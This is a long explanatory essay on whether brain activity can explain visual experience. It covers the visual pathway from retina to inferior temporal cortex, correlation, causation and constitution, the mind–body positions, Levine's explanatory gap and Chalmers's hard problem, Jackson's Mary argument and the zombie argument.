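# Can brain activity explain what it is like to see? Visual experience, neural circuits and what an account of mind–brain interaction must state

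## Seeing, the visual brain and the positions in dispute

When a person looks at a red rose, nerve cells in the eye and the brain become active, and there is also something it is like for that person to see the flower. How the activity relates to the experience is the visual form of the mind–body problem, the question of how mental life relates to the physical body. Philosophers have argued about it in roughly its present terms since the seventeenth century. Neuroscientists began to study it seriously around 1990, when Francis Crick and Christof Koch called for a search for the brain activity that goes with consciousness. Vision became the favourite case, largely because researchers know the visual brain in detail.

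### The rose as a chain of events

The petals of a red rose reflect mostly long-wavelength light. The lens focuses it on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, where cones (the light-sensitive cells for daylight vision) absorb it. People normally have three kinds of cone, and this light affects the long-wavelength kind more than the others. After some processing inside the retina, the signal reaches the ganglion cells, about a million in each eye, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Most of these fibres run to a relay in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, whose cells send fibres to V1, the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head. From V1, one route leads through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, towards the side and underside of the brain. Another leads up towards the parietal lobe. Fibres also run back from later areas to earlier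 ones.

From the ganglion cells onward, the signal travels as spikes, which are brief, large changes in the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. Each spike runs along the cell's fibre to the next cells. Spikes are much alike, so researchers usually count how many a cell fires in a given interval. A visual cell changes its firing rate when the right sort of light falls in one region of the scene, which neuroscientists call its receptive field. A ganglion cell's receptive field is a small spot. Many V1 cells respond to an edge at one particular tilt. Receptive fields in IT are often ten or twenty degrees across, and one degree is about twice the width of the full moon.

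Drawing on recordings in monkeys, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) report in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* that each area in the series begins to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before, and that a first wave of activity has spread through much of IT about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye. *Characterizing Spatiotemporal Population Receptive Fields in Human Visual Cortex with fMRI* estimates the timing in people from functional MRI, which measures the changes in blood flow that accompany nerve activity. The response peaks after about 50 to 110 milliseconds in V1 and 80 to 200 in VO, an area further along. These are peak times and the monkey figures are onsets, so the numbers do not match exactly, but the areas respond in the same order.

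The pattern of activity across many cells in IT distinguishes a rose from a teacup, and no single cell stands for the rose. One typical cell, tested with 213 pictures of objects, responded strongly to about a tenth of them. A computer program that multiplies the spike counts of a few hundred cells by weights and adds them up can tell objects apart even when the objects move or change size. As DiCarlo and colleagues point out, the chain from the retina to IT cannot create information about the object. Whatever information IT carries was already in the retina, but in a form so tangled that no simple sum could extract it.

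The visual system devotes far more cells to the centre of the scene than to the edges. Vision is sharpest at the fovea, the small central patch of the retina that people direct at whatever they look at. Kupers, Benson and colleagues (2022), in *Asymmetries around the visual field*, compared cones, midget ganglion cells (the most common type of ganglion cell) and V1. At the very centre, each cone feeds a pair of midget ganglion cells. From 1 to 20 degrees away from the centre, the density of cones falls tenfold and that of midget ganglion cells eightyfold. The centre takes up an even larger share of V1 than the ganglion cells alone would predict. Someone looking at the heart of the rose therefore gets finely sampled signals from a few petals and coarse ones from the vase. People make three or four saccades, or rapid shifts of gaze, each second, and each one changes which parts of the scene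 are finely sampled.

V1 is also a map of the scene, in which neighbouring points drive neighbouring cells. The left half of the scene is mapped in the right half of the brain, and vice versa. The review *Cortical field maps across human sensory cortex* describes such maps found across much of human visual cortex, including V2, V3 and the human counterpart of V4. In monkeys, the map is crude in the rear part of IT, and DiCarlo and colleagues knew of none further forward.

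Visual areas also differ in which stimuli they respond to most. Researchers usually locate the human motion region, hMT+, by finding cortex that responds more to moving dots than to still ones, as *Functional localization of visual motion area FST in humans* describes. In *Color-Biased Regions of the Ventral Visual Pathway*, Lafer-Sousa, Conway and Kanwisher (2016) showed 13 people film clips in colour and in grey. The regions that responded more to the colour clips lay in a band between cortex selective for faces and cortex selective for places.

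The specialisation is only partial, though. Taylor and Xu (2022), in *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction across the human ventral visual pathway*, decoded both the colour and the form of a stimulus from activity in V1 to V4 and in most of the regions labelled as colour or shape regions. Pennock, Racey and colleagues (2023), in *Color-biased regions in the ventral visual pathway are food-selective*, analysed scans of eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs and found that "colour" cortex also responds selectively to food. So neither the rose nor its red is represented in a single place in the cortex.

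### The rose as an experience

The person looking at the flower would describe none of this. They see a single rose some distance away, its red deeper in the folds. Philosophers call the felt quality of an experience, such as how red looks, its phenomenal character, and the phrase "what it is like" comes from a 1974 paper by Thomas Nagel. This quality is distinct from the redness of the petals. Mørch (2023) points out in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* that a person can experience red in a dream with nothing red nearby, and that a red apple keeps its surface properties when nobody is looking at it.

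Phenomenal character also differs from what a person can do with visual information, such as naming the colour or picking the red flower out of a bunch. The philosopher Ned Block made this distinction in 1995, calling the two "phenomenal" and "access" consciousness. Whether one ever occurs without the other is disputed. Scientists rely on access consciousness to study phenomenal consciousness, because they learn about someone else's experience from what that person says and does.

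### Three questions

Three questions about brain activity and visual experience are easy to confuse. The first is whether the experience varies with brain activity. The second is whether it consists in brain activity, so that there is nothing more to it. The third is whether brain activity explains it, so that someone who understood the activity would see why the experience feels as it does.

In 2025 Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels, neuroscientists in Tübingen, published scans of 15 people who looked at three colours at two levels of brightness. They could tell from the scans which colour a person was looking at. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans* adds that each colour had its own spatial pattern of activity within each visual area, much the same from brain to brain. Yet Bannert, in Technology Networks'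 *Do we all see red the same way*, declined to conclude that one person's red looks like another's. Even a perfect experiment, covering every shade and every human being, would leave open whether seeing red is that pattern of activity or an effect of it, and why the pattern goes with the look of red rather than the look of green.

The second and third questions are also distinct. Striking a match explains the flame, but the flame does not consist in the striking. A child who reads that water is H2O learns what water consists in without learning why it freezes. More chemistry would explain the freezing, but many philosophers suspect that more neuroscience would not explain the look of red in the same way. They call this apparent failure of any physical or functional description to explain how red looks the explanatory gap.

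### Correlation, causation, constitution

Two things correlate when they reliably go together, whatever the reason. *The 'correlates' in neural correlates of consciousness* argues that a brain event that varies with an experience may be its substrate, a prerequisite for it or a consequence of it. Signals from the retina are normally a prerequisite for seeing the rose, and forming a memory of it is a consequence.

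Causation is a relation between distinct things, one of which brings about the other. It can be easy to mistake which is the cause. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel, in *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, gives the example of Tucson, Arizona, which has many asthmatics because people with asthma move there for the dry air, which is supposed to help, and not because the air makes people ill. Two things can also occur together because a third causes both, as when a drop in air pressure brings on a storm and moves the barometer.

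When one thing constitutes another, there is no second thing for it to cause. Kriegel notes that walking out of a shop with unpaid goods does not cause a breach of the law, because it *is* one. That holds by definition, but other cases of constitution have to be discovered. When chemists found H2O wherever they found water, they did not infer that the H2O produced the water.

Causation and constitution differ in whether the brain activity could occur without the experience. If a law of nature makes certain brain activity cause the experience of red, the activity could occur without the experience in a world with different laws. If the experience consists in the activity, no possible world has the activity without the experience, just as none has a glass of H2O with no water in it. Kozuch and Kriegel, in *Correlation, causation, constitution*, distinguish constitution from identity, which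 is a closer relation. If the experience of red is identical to neural state N, no creature without N can have it, whereas constitution allows some other state to make up the same experience in a different kind of brain.

Brain damage shows how hard it can be to tell these relations apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) observes that we would expect a lesion that removes N to remove the experience too, whether N caused the experience, constituted it or was identical with it.

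### The positions

Most philosophers today are physicalists, who hold that everything, including experience, is either physical or necessarily determined by the physical. The simplest version is the *identity theory*, which U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart put forward in the 1950s. It holds that seeing red is a certain kind of activity in the visual brain, so "the experience" and "the activity" are two names for the same thing.

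*Functionalism*, as developed by Hilary Putnam and David Armstrong, defines an experience by its causes and effects. To see red is to be in whatever state is normally caused by red things and leads people to call them red, reach for them and remember them. In humans, neurons fill this role, though in another creature something else might.

*Illusionism* is the most radical of the physicalist views here. Its best-known defender, Keith Frankish, denies that experiences have phenomenal character. He thinks people see roses and tell them from lilies, but are mistaken in believing that an inner felt redness accompanies the seeing, and that science should explain why they make this mistake.

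Dualists reject all three. *Property dualism* holds that brains have experiential properties that are neither physical nor necessitated by physical properties. David Chalmers, its leading contemporary defender, thinks psychophysical laws connect the two kinds of property and are as basic as the laws of physics. Kozuch and Kriegel give the form of such a law: "under conditions C, neural feature N causes phenomenal property P". *Substance dualism* holds that the mind is a thing separate from the body. René Descartes held that the mind thinks and takes up no space, and that during life it is joined to a body, which takes up space and does not think.

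Those two views concern what experience is. Three more concern what causes what, and a dualist of either kind can hold any of them. According to *interactionism*, brain events cause experiences and experiences cause brain events. Descartes held this view and thought that mind and body met in the pineal gland, near the middle of the brain. According to *epiphenomenalism*, brain events cause experiences, but experiences cause nothing physical. In 1874 T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine sounds but which does nothing to drive it. According to *parallelism*, neither causes the other. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that God had arranged mind and body at the beginning so that each follows its own course and the two always match.

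*Russellian monism*, named after Bertrand Russell, fits neither camp neatly. On this view, physics describes what matter does and how its parts relate, but not what matter is in itself. That intrinsic nature is either experiential or something from which experience can arise, and in a brain it makes up what the person feels.

| Position | Does the experience vary with brain activity? | Does it consist in brain activity? | Does brain activity explain it? |
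|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | Yes | Yes, it is that activity | Yes, though some holders grant that the link will go on seeming arbitrary |
| Functionalism | Yes | Yes, in activity with the right causes and effects | Yes, by filling the causal role that defines it |
| Illusionism | The seeming does; there is no phenomenal character to vary | The seeming does | It explains why people believe in phenomenal character |
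| Property dualism | Yes, by law | No | Only together with psychophysical laws |
| Substance dualism | Yes, while mind and body are joined | No, it belongs to the mind | Not alone; the nature of the mind comes in too |
| Interactionism | Yes, with influence both ways | No | In part, as a cause |
| Epiphenomenalism | Yes, with influence one way | No | As its cause, given a law that links them |
| Parallelism | Yes, in step | No | No; a common source explains the match |
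| Russellian monism | Yes | Yes, in what that activity is in itself | Not as physics describes it |

### Whether an experiment could decide

The first column is almost uniform, so more correlations alone will do little to distinguish these positions. Kriegel asked whether any measurement could separate causation from constitution, and considered two.

Timing does not readily show whether a brain state causes an experience or constitutes it. A cause normally comes slightly before its effect, whereas H2O does not exist before the water it constitutes. But suppose the brain passes through state N1 and then N2, and the experience starts at the same moment as N2. A dualist can say that N1 caused the experience, a physicalist can say that N2 constitutes it, and the recording fits both accounts. The experience is also hard to time. An instrument can time the brain event, but only the person's own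 introspection can time the experience, and introspection takes a while. To correct for the delay, an experimenter would have to know exactly when the introspective state begins. That state is itself conscious, so timing it raises the same problem.

The other is mechanism. Chemists can find intermediate steps between the striking of a match and the flame, but not between H2O and water. Finding such steps between brain activity and experience would therefore suggest that brain activity causes experience rather than being identical to it. But causes at the most basic level of nature have no intermediate steps either, and Chalmers's dualism places the link between brain activity and experience at that level, so both sides predict that investigators will find no steps in between.

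Kriegel could think of no third test, but he is not entirely convinced that none exists. He recalls a remark attributed to Wittgenstein that it is nonsense to suppose anyone will ever walk on the moon.

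## What the explanatory gap is

The question of why a physical process goes with one visual experience rather than another is older than neuroscience. In 1690 John Locke wrote that our sensations bear no intelligible relation to the particles that cause them by striking our senses, and that God had simply attached the sensations to the particles. Joseph Levine named this difficulty the explanatory gap in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). His argument reworks Saul Kripke's argument against the identity theory and is easier to follow alongside it.

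### Kripke on heat and pain

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) asked what would follow if a sensation and a brain state were the same thing. His example was pain and the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. He admitted that he knew almost nothing about C-fibres, but his argument does not depend on them.

Some phrases pick out whoever happens to fit them. "The inventor of bifocals" picks out Benjamin Franklin, but he might never have invented anything. The name "Benjamin Franklin" picks out the same man in every possible situation. Kripke called such terms rigid designators, and he argued that "heat", "molecular motion", "pain" and "C-fibre firing" are all rigid. If two rigid terms pick out the same thing, they do so in every possible situation, because a thing cannot fail to be itself. So anyone who says that pain is C-fibre firing must hold that neither could occur without the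 other.

It certainly seems that they could. But it also seems that heat might have turned out to be something other than molecular motion, and we don't reject the physics for that reason. Kripke could explain the illusion about heat. We pick out heat by the sensation it gives us, so when we seem to imagine heat without molecular motion, we are really imagining a world where moving molecules do not make anyone feel warm, or where something else does. Such a world is possible, and heat is still molecular motion in it.

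Kripke could find no similar explanation for pain. If C-fibres fire and nobody feels it as pain, there is no pain, because pain does not exist apart from how it feels. In Kripke's illustration, God need only set molecules moving to make heat. To make pain, it seems, God would have to make creatures' C-fibres fire and also let them feel the firing as pain, "and not as a tickle, or as warmth, or as nothing". If that second step is needed, pain and C-fibre firing are different things. Kripke thought this counted heavily against the usual forms of materialism, the older name for physicalism, but he did not call it a proof, because a physicalist might still find another way to explain why the two seem separable.

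### Levine's weaker conclusion

Levine shared Kripke's intuition that pain could occur without C-fibre firing, but thought it supported a weaker conclusion. A physicalist can always reply that pain without C-fibre firing is impossible, however easily we imagine it. Levine's conclusion was therefore about our understanding. He argued that "pain is C-fibre firing" leaves something unexplained even if it is true, whereas "heat is molecular motion" does not.

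Before anyone knew about molecules, people thought of heat as whatever makes us feel warm, makes mercury expand and makes some gases rise. Chemistry and physics show how moving molecules can do these things, which leaves nothing more to understand about heat. Someone might still ask why warmth feels the way it does, but Levine regarded that as a question about experience rather than about heat.

Pain has a causal role. A pin breaks the skin and excites nerve endings, these excite the C-fibres, and the C-fibres set off the movement that pulls the hand away. This explains a good deal about pain. But we also think of pain as something that feels a certain way, and nothing about C-fibre firing makes it fit that feeling better than any other. Identifying pain with C-fibre firing turns the feeling into "merely a brute fact". Levine thought that this is why we find it so easy to imagine one without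 the other.

The same reasoning applies to the rose. If neuroscientists traced every step from the cones to the colour-biased regions of the cortex, they could explain how the person tells the flower from its leaves and why she calls it red. They could give a similar account for the green leaves. Levine, who used a ripe McIntosh apple and a cucumber as his examples, observed that we can just as easily imagine the account for green going with the look of red. Some philosophers doubt that red and green could be swapped without changing their relations to other colours. Even so, the account of the cells does not explain why the petals look the way they do.

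Functionalism does not obviously help, since one can still ask why a state with the causes and effects of seeing red should feel the way it does.

Levine also considered whether we should expect an explanation of experience at all. As he understood it, the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity, follows from no deeper law, and he accepted that. He admitted that he had no complete answer, because he had no theory of what makes a phenomenon intelligible. But experience appears only in highly organised things such as brains, and he thought it odd for a basic fact of nature to appear at that level. This is a particular difficulty for physicalists. Chalmers, who proposes basic psychophysical laws, accepts the oddity.

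The gap also makes it hard to know which identities between mental and physical states are true. Levine imagined aliens who behave as we do when hurt, but who have hydraulic nervous systems with "D-valves" that open where our C-fibres would fire. If pain is C-fibre firing, the aliens feel no pain, but if pain is C-fibre firing *or* D-valve opening, they do. Everything we could observe in human beings fits both hypotheses. If we knew which feature of C-fibre firing made it hurt, we could check whether D-valve opening had that feature too.

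### The hard problem and the three gaps

In 1995 Chalmers gave the difficulty its more famous name, the "hard problem". He called it an "easy" problem to explain how people tell stimuli apart, report their own mental states, or wake and fall asleep. He expected the details to take a century or two, but researchers already know they are looking for a mechanism that performs each function. The hard problem is to explain why any of this comes with experience.

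*Review of David J. Chalmers, Constructing the World* (2014) credits Chalmers with turning the explanatory gap into the hard problem. The gap is a shortcoming in our existing explanations, and the hard problem is the task of remedying it. Levine's argument did not rule out physicalism, but Chalmers concluded that no physical account could close the gap.

Both names cover more than one question. Susan Hurley and Alva Noë separated three in 2003, and Dung, in *Against the explanatory argument for enactivism*, sets them out:

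- The *absolute* gap is the lack of an explanation of why brain activity should come with any experience at all.
- The *intermodal* gap is the lack of an explanation of why certain activity comes with, say, visual experience and not auditory experience.
- The *intramodal* gap is the lack of an explanation of why it comes with one experience and not another of the same sense, such as red and not green.

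The last two are comparative, because they take for granted that there is some experience. Levine's apple and cucumber illustrate the intramodal gap.

Hurley and Noë set the absolute gap aside and tried to narrow the other two by looking beyond the brain. On their view, called sensorimotor enactivism, perceiving means using a practical understanding of how one's movements change what reaches the senses. Moving the eyes changes what one sees but not what one smells, and one object can hide another from sight. These patterns are supposed to let us understand why seeing has a visual character.

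Enactivists cite a device that Paul Bach-y-Rita developed, in which a camera drives a pad that presses patterns onto a blind person's skin. After practice, users reported something like seeing objects loom towards them, but only if they had controlled the camera themselves.

Dung grants that this is illuminating but denies that it gives enactivism an advantage. A bare list of physical facts explains no experience, even if it covers the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. If theorists may add a higher-level account of what the parts do, brain-based theories can be just as illuminating. His example is the global workspace theory, which holds that a representation becomes conscious when widely separated brain systems can all use it. If certain cells respond to red surfaces and their signal reaches the workspace, that explains why the person is conscious of red and not of a sound.

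This may well narrow the intermodal gap, but it does less to narrow the intramodal one, because we can imagine the same cells sending the same signal to the same systems while the petals look green.

### Does explaining mean deducing?

Levine had no precise standard for what would close the gap, but Chalmers and Jackson (2001) proposed one in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*. They argued that we can explain something in physical terms only if we can, at least in principle, deduce it from the physical facts.

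They began with P, the whole truth about the world in the language of fundamental physics. P does not rule out angels, so they added T, a statement that the world contains nothing beyond what the other statements require. P and T describe the world as a map does, so they added I, a "you are here" marker. Finally they added Q, the whole truth about what everyone's experiences are like, since we recognise green or hot things partly by how they look or feel. Let M be any ordinary truth about the natural world, such as that water is H2O. Their claim is that an ideal reasoner who grasps the concepts in M can know, with no further observation, that

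PQTI → M

or in words, that if P, Q, T and I are all true, M is true as well.

Someone who knew where all the H2O was, how it behaved, and how it looked and tasted could work out that it was water without needing a definition of water. Chalmers and Jackson compare this to the case of Smith, who has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. We can tell that Smith's belief is not knowledge, even though four decades of attempts had produced no agreed definition of knowledge.

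The question about experience is whether P, T and I are enough to deduce Q. Chalmers and Jackson did not try to settle this in the paper, but they pointed out that the deduction of facts about water gives no reason to think P, T and I are enough. That deduction derives facts about the structure and behaviour of matter from other such facts, and it relies on Q for the facts about how things look. They argued that if Q does not follow from P, T and I, physics cannot explain experience the way it explains water.

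They were replying to Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, who had argued in 1999 that even facts about water fail this test. Polger points out in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction* that the question matters because some arguments against physicalism depend on a contrast between experience and cases like water. If nobody can deduce the facts about water either, our failure to deduce the look of red is no special problem for physicalism.

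Block and Stalnaker imagined a woman who knows nothing about molecules until she receives a complete physical theory and a microscopic description of water boiling. She cannot conclude that the description is of boiling water, because for all she knows the liquid in her own lakes is something else. They also imagined "ghost heat", a non-physical substance that has the same effects as molecular motion. The microphysical facts do not rule it out, and we dismiss it only because we prefer simple theories.

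Chalmers and Jackson answered that I, the information locating the woman in the world, would tell her what is in her lakes, and that T, the statement that the world contains nothing beyond what the rest of the description requires, would rule out ghost heat. Block and Stalnaker also raised a harder objection, that when we judge by reflection alone what would count as water, we rely on scientific beliefs we have absorbed, such as the belief that nature is fairly simple. Chalmers and Jackson replied that such beliefs may have shaped our concepts without being our grounds for the judgement, since we can also judge what would count as water in a world where nature was not simple.

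These replies deal with the particular cases. But no human could carry out the deduction, so the claim that water passes the test rests on a judgement about what an ideal reasoner could do. Neither side claims it can deduce what red looks like.

### Do identities need explaining?

Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, doubts that the facts about water can be deduced, but he mainly argues that a deduction would not explain anything extra. Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens may ask why he had two names, but it makes no sense to ask why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. If seeing red is a certain kind of activity in V4, it is just as pointless to ask why that activity feels like seeing red. Even if we had learned of this identity only by observation, it could still explain, for instance, why the experience has the causes and effects it does.

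Papineau argues that something seems to be missing because we never quite believe that the experience is identical to the brain activity. People who call themselves physicalists say that the brain "generates" experience, though nobody says that H2O generates water. One explanation he offers for this disbelief is that thinking about the experience of red often involves picturing red, whereas thinking about V4 does not. The thought about V4 therefore seems to leave the experience out, although a thought can be about an experience without containing one.

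Pär Sundström objected that if this account were right, we would also resist the statement that the experience of red is John's most noticeable experience at the moment, and we do not. Papineau thought the objection fair but not conclusive.

Chalmers and Jackson had already replied to the claim that identities need no explanation. They argued that someone who knew everything DNA does in reproduction and development could work out that genes are DNA, even if it is odd to ask why they are. Similarly, someone who knew who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, and under what name, could work out that Twain was Clemens. But nobody could work out in this way that seeing red is activity in V4. A physicalist would have to add that identity to the physical facts as a separate principle, just as a dualist adds a psychophysical law.

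In *Against Identity Theories*, McGinn doubts that "heat is molecular motion" is an identity statement, because people do not normally say the reverse, that molecular motion is heat, and because ordinary identity statements do not tell us the nature of anything. If he is right, the Mark Twain example is a poor guide to what statements about the brain leave unexplained.

Papineau is right that if we fully accepted an identity, it would be odd to keep asking why it held. But this does not help us choose between identities. He is neutral on whether an experience is a specific kind of brain activity or something more general that a different sort of brain could share, and Levine's D-valves show why studying human brains alone may not settle the question.

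### Missing knowledge or limited minds

Two other philosophers accept that the gap is real but attribute it to our ignorance. Daniel Stoljar argues that we do not yet know all the physical or other non-experiential facts that bear on experience. He imagines slugs living on a mosaic of triangular and pie-slice tiles. The slugs can detect triangles and whole circles, but not the slices that make up the circles. A clever slug might conclude that circles are something in addition to the tiles, because no arrangement of triangles makes a circle.

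Stoljar's view has a precedent in chemistry. In 1925 C. D. Broad thought that nobody could deduce the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine, but within a few years quantum mechanics had begun to explain chemical bonds. Chalmers replies that we will learn more about structure and behaviour from new physics of the usual kind. Chemists needed that kind of knowledge, but it is not obviously what we need to explain the look of red.

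McGinn argued in 1989 that we may never be able to understand how the brain gives rise to experience. He thinks some natural property of the brain accounts for experience, so nothing miraculous is involved. But introspection shows us experiences and not the brain, while the senses show us the brain only as an object in space. Neither shows us how the two connect. He thinks theories based on what the senses show won't reveal the connection either, because they never need to mention experience. Just as a monkey cannot grasp what an electron is, we may be unable to form the concept we need.

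Neither view identifies the missing fact, so neither is easy to test. But they show that one can take the gap seriously without becoming a dualist.

### The question in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether a science of consciousness should try to close the gap. Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, report that some want to explain only functions while others also want to explain felt quality, and that most neuroscientific models deal only with the objective side. They concentrate on integrated information theory, which says that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects in a physical system. They find a tension between the theory's claim that experience comes first and its aim of accounting for experience in physical terms, and they suggest that a good explanation may not describe a mechanism and might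 instead be mathematical, for example. The theory assumes that experience and causal structure are identical, so Chalmers and Jackson's complaint about unexplained identities applies to it as well.

Levine's views have changed since 1983. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, in his later work he increasingly doubts that physicalism can explain experience and leans towards strong emergentism, the view that experience arises from organised matter but is something new that no account of the parts could explain.

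In September 2026 the magazine *Skeptic* published opposing articles on whether the hard problem has a solution. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is a Soluble One*, Whittenberger (2026) thinks it does, and cites the effects of brain damage and drugs on the mind as strong evidence for materialism. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is an Insoluble One*, Shermer (2026) calls the problem a "known unknowable". He argues that to know fully what it is like to be a dolphin, he would have to be a dolphin, and then he would no longer be a human wondering about dolphins. Since nothing can be both human and dolphin, he concludes, the problem is logically impossible to solve.

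Shermer's argument may show that we cannot fully know what it is like to be another kind of creature, but Levine and Chalmers raised a different problem. The person looking at the rose already has the experience, and she can still wonder why that activity in her own brain goes with the look of red.

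## From the gap to dualism: Mary and the zombies

Levine took the explanatory gap to show only that we do not understand how experience relates to the brain. Two well-known arguments start from much the same gap and conclude that experience is not physical. One is about Mary, a scientist who has never seen red, and the other is about zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to us but feel nothing.

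### Fred and Mary

Frank Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, began with a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups. If someone blindfolds him, shuffles the tomatoes and removes the blindfold, he sorts them into the same groups again. Fred says he sees two colours where other people see only red, and that the two are as different as yellow and blue. Physiologists find that his visual system separates two groups of wavelengths that ours does not. Suppose we learned every physical fact about Fred's eyes, brain and behaviour. Jackson thought we still would not know what the extra colour looks like. If surgeons then gave one of us Fred's visual system, that person would find out, so we must have missed something about Fred's experience.

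Mary makes the same point with an ordinary colour. She is a brilliant scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She knows everything physical that happens when people see something red, including how light on the retina leads them to say "red". Then she leaves the room and sees a rose. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something. With each step written out, the argument runs:

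1. In the room, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing red.
2. When she first sees red, she learns something.
3. What she learns is a fact, and not only a skill.
4. It is not a fact that she already knew in another form.
5. So some fact about seeing red is not physical, and physicalism is false.

Jackson separated this from Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat. Only Fred can know "from the inside" that he himself is the one having his experience, and physicalists can accept that. Jackson objected that the physical facts leave out a property of the experience, which other people could come to know if they had Fred's eyes.

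At least one real person has been in a position something like Mary's. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge* mentions Knut Nordby, a colour-blind colour scientist who wrote about the argument. But Nordby could not start seeing colour, as Mary does when she leaves the room, so his case does not test premise 2.

### Four places to object

Some physicalists doubt that anyone can imagine what premise 1 requires. Gertler reports in *Dualism* that they point out that neuroscience is young and physics unfinished, so we have little idea what Mary would know. Dualists reply, much as Chalmers replied to Stoljar, that the details do not matter, because more facts about structure and behaviour would still leave out the look of red. Gertler adds that our ignorance about future science also gives us less reason to be confident that it will explain everything.

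Daniel Dennett attacked premise 2 in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). In his version of the story, Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. She notices the trick at once, because she already knows exactly how blue and yellow things affect her nervous system, including the thoughts they would cause. Dennett argued that we expect Mary to be surprised only because we imagine someone who knows a great deal, not someone who knows everything. The story makes it plausible that Mary could name the colour once she saw it, but it is less clear that she could have known beforehand how it would look.

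The philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, rejected premise 3. Chemistry lessons cannot teach people what Vegemite, a yeast spread, tastes like if they have never tasted it. Lewis thought that tasting it gives them the abilities to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict whether they would want more Vegemite ice cream. He credited this idea to Laurence Nemirow, who had set it out in 1979. Lewis compared the case to a machine that stores facts and also makes templates of the patterns it meets. If the machine has a full description of a pattern but no template for it, it is missing an ability but no information.

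A common objection is that people can tell apart far more reds than they can remember. Someone staring at one exact shade seems to know what it is like to see it, even if she cannot pick it out or picture it a minute later. If so, knowing what it is like is not the ability to recognise or imagine the shade. Lewis could reply that she has the ability while she is looking, but then the ability amounts to little more than having the experience and attending to it.

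Most physicalists who think Mary does learn something reject premise 4. On their view, she comes to think about an old fact in a new way, much as someone who knows that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* may later learn that Samuel Clemens did. Mary already knew about the experience of seeing red under its scientific description. When she sees the rose, she can also think of that experience as *this* one.

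### Jackson changes his mind

In 1982 Jackson believed that experiences have no effect on the physical world. That belief later led him to give up his argument about Mary. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he argues that Mary's change from not knowing to knowing what red looks like has purely physical causes. Light strikes her eyes, and the experience leaves a memory trace. He held that our opinions should not go beyond what the best account of their causes requires. If only physical things caused Mary's new opinion, then it gives her no reason to believe in anything non-physical. This will not persuade interactionists, who deny that the causes are purely physical.

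Jackson then had to explain why the argument had seemed so convincing. *Mind and Illusion* develops his answer, which relies on representationalism, the view that an experience's phenomenal character is a matter of how it represents the world. When we describe an experience of a red square, we are describing how things would have to be for the experience to be accurate. The experience itself is neither red nor square. Someone can believe in fairies when there are none, and an experience can represent a simple, glowing redness without anything having that property. So when Mary sees the rose, she enters a new kind of representational state and gains the abilities that Lewis described, but she learns of no new property.

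Torin Alter disagrees. According to Closer to Truth's *Jackson's Representationalism and the Knowledge Argument*, he thinks the old difficulty returns in a new form, because a physicalist must now show that Mary could work out in her room what it is like to represent red visually. Jackson thought she could in principle, because theories of representation deal with causes, correlations and evolutionary history, all of which she can study. He conceded that nobody had yet worked out such a theory.

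### The zombie argument

Chalmers gave the zombie argument its best-known form in 1996, though versions date from the 1970s. A zombie in this sense is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person, with no experience at all. It has nothing to do with the shuffling monsters of horror films. When its retinas take in light from a rose, its brain goes through the same states as ours, and it says how lovely the red is. But there is nothing it is like to be a zombie. The argument has three premises:

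1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, experience is not physical.

Together these imply that experience is not physical.

Jackson preferred his own argument because many people sincerely deny the intuition behind this one. He noted that Robert Kirk, who had once shared it, had come to doubt it.

Those who deny premise 1 think zombies seem conceivable only because we leave out most of the details. A schoolchild may think she can imagine a gas whose molecules behave exactly like those of hot air but which is not hot, and learning more physics would correct the mistake. Chalmers accepts that a first impression can be wrong, but claims that even an ideal reasoner would find no contradiction in the idea of a zombie. Finding one would require a conceptual link between facts about structure and behaviour and facts about experience,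 and he sees no candidate. Functionalists think their definition of experience supplies the link, because it defines experience by its causes and effects, and the zombie's brain states have all the right ones.

Far more physicalists reject premise 2. We can apparently conceive of water that is not H2O, but if Kripke is right, such water is impossible. Chalmers answers with two-dimensional semantics, a theory on which many words apply to possible worlds in two different ways.

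In an imagined world, the lakes contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. If that world turned out to be our own, "water" would refer to XYZ, since we would have been calling XYZ "water" all along. Given that our lakes actually contain H2O, however, the imagined world contains no water, because XYZ only resembles it. Someone who conceives of water that is not H2O has therefore conceived of a real possibility, the XYZ world, but misdescribed it. Chalmers holds that anything conceivable under ideal reasoning corresponds to some possible world in this way.

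The question is then whether we have misdescribed the zombie world too. Chalmers thinks we cannot have misdescribed the missing experience because, as Kripke argued about pain, whatever feels like seeing red is an experience of seeing red. The two ways of applying a word therefore agree for words about experience, but they may not agree for physical words. "Mass" might pick out whatever plays a certain role in our world, and in the zombie world something with a different inner nature might play that role. Chalmers therefore concludes that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

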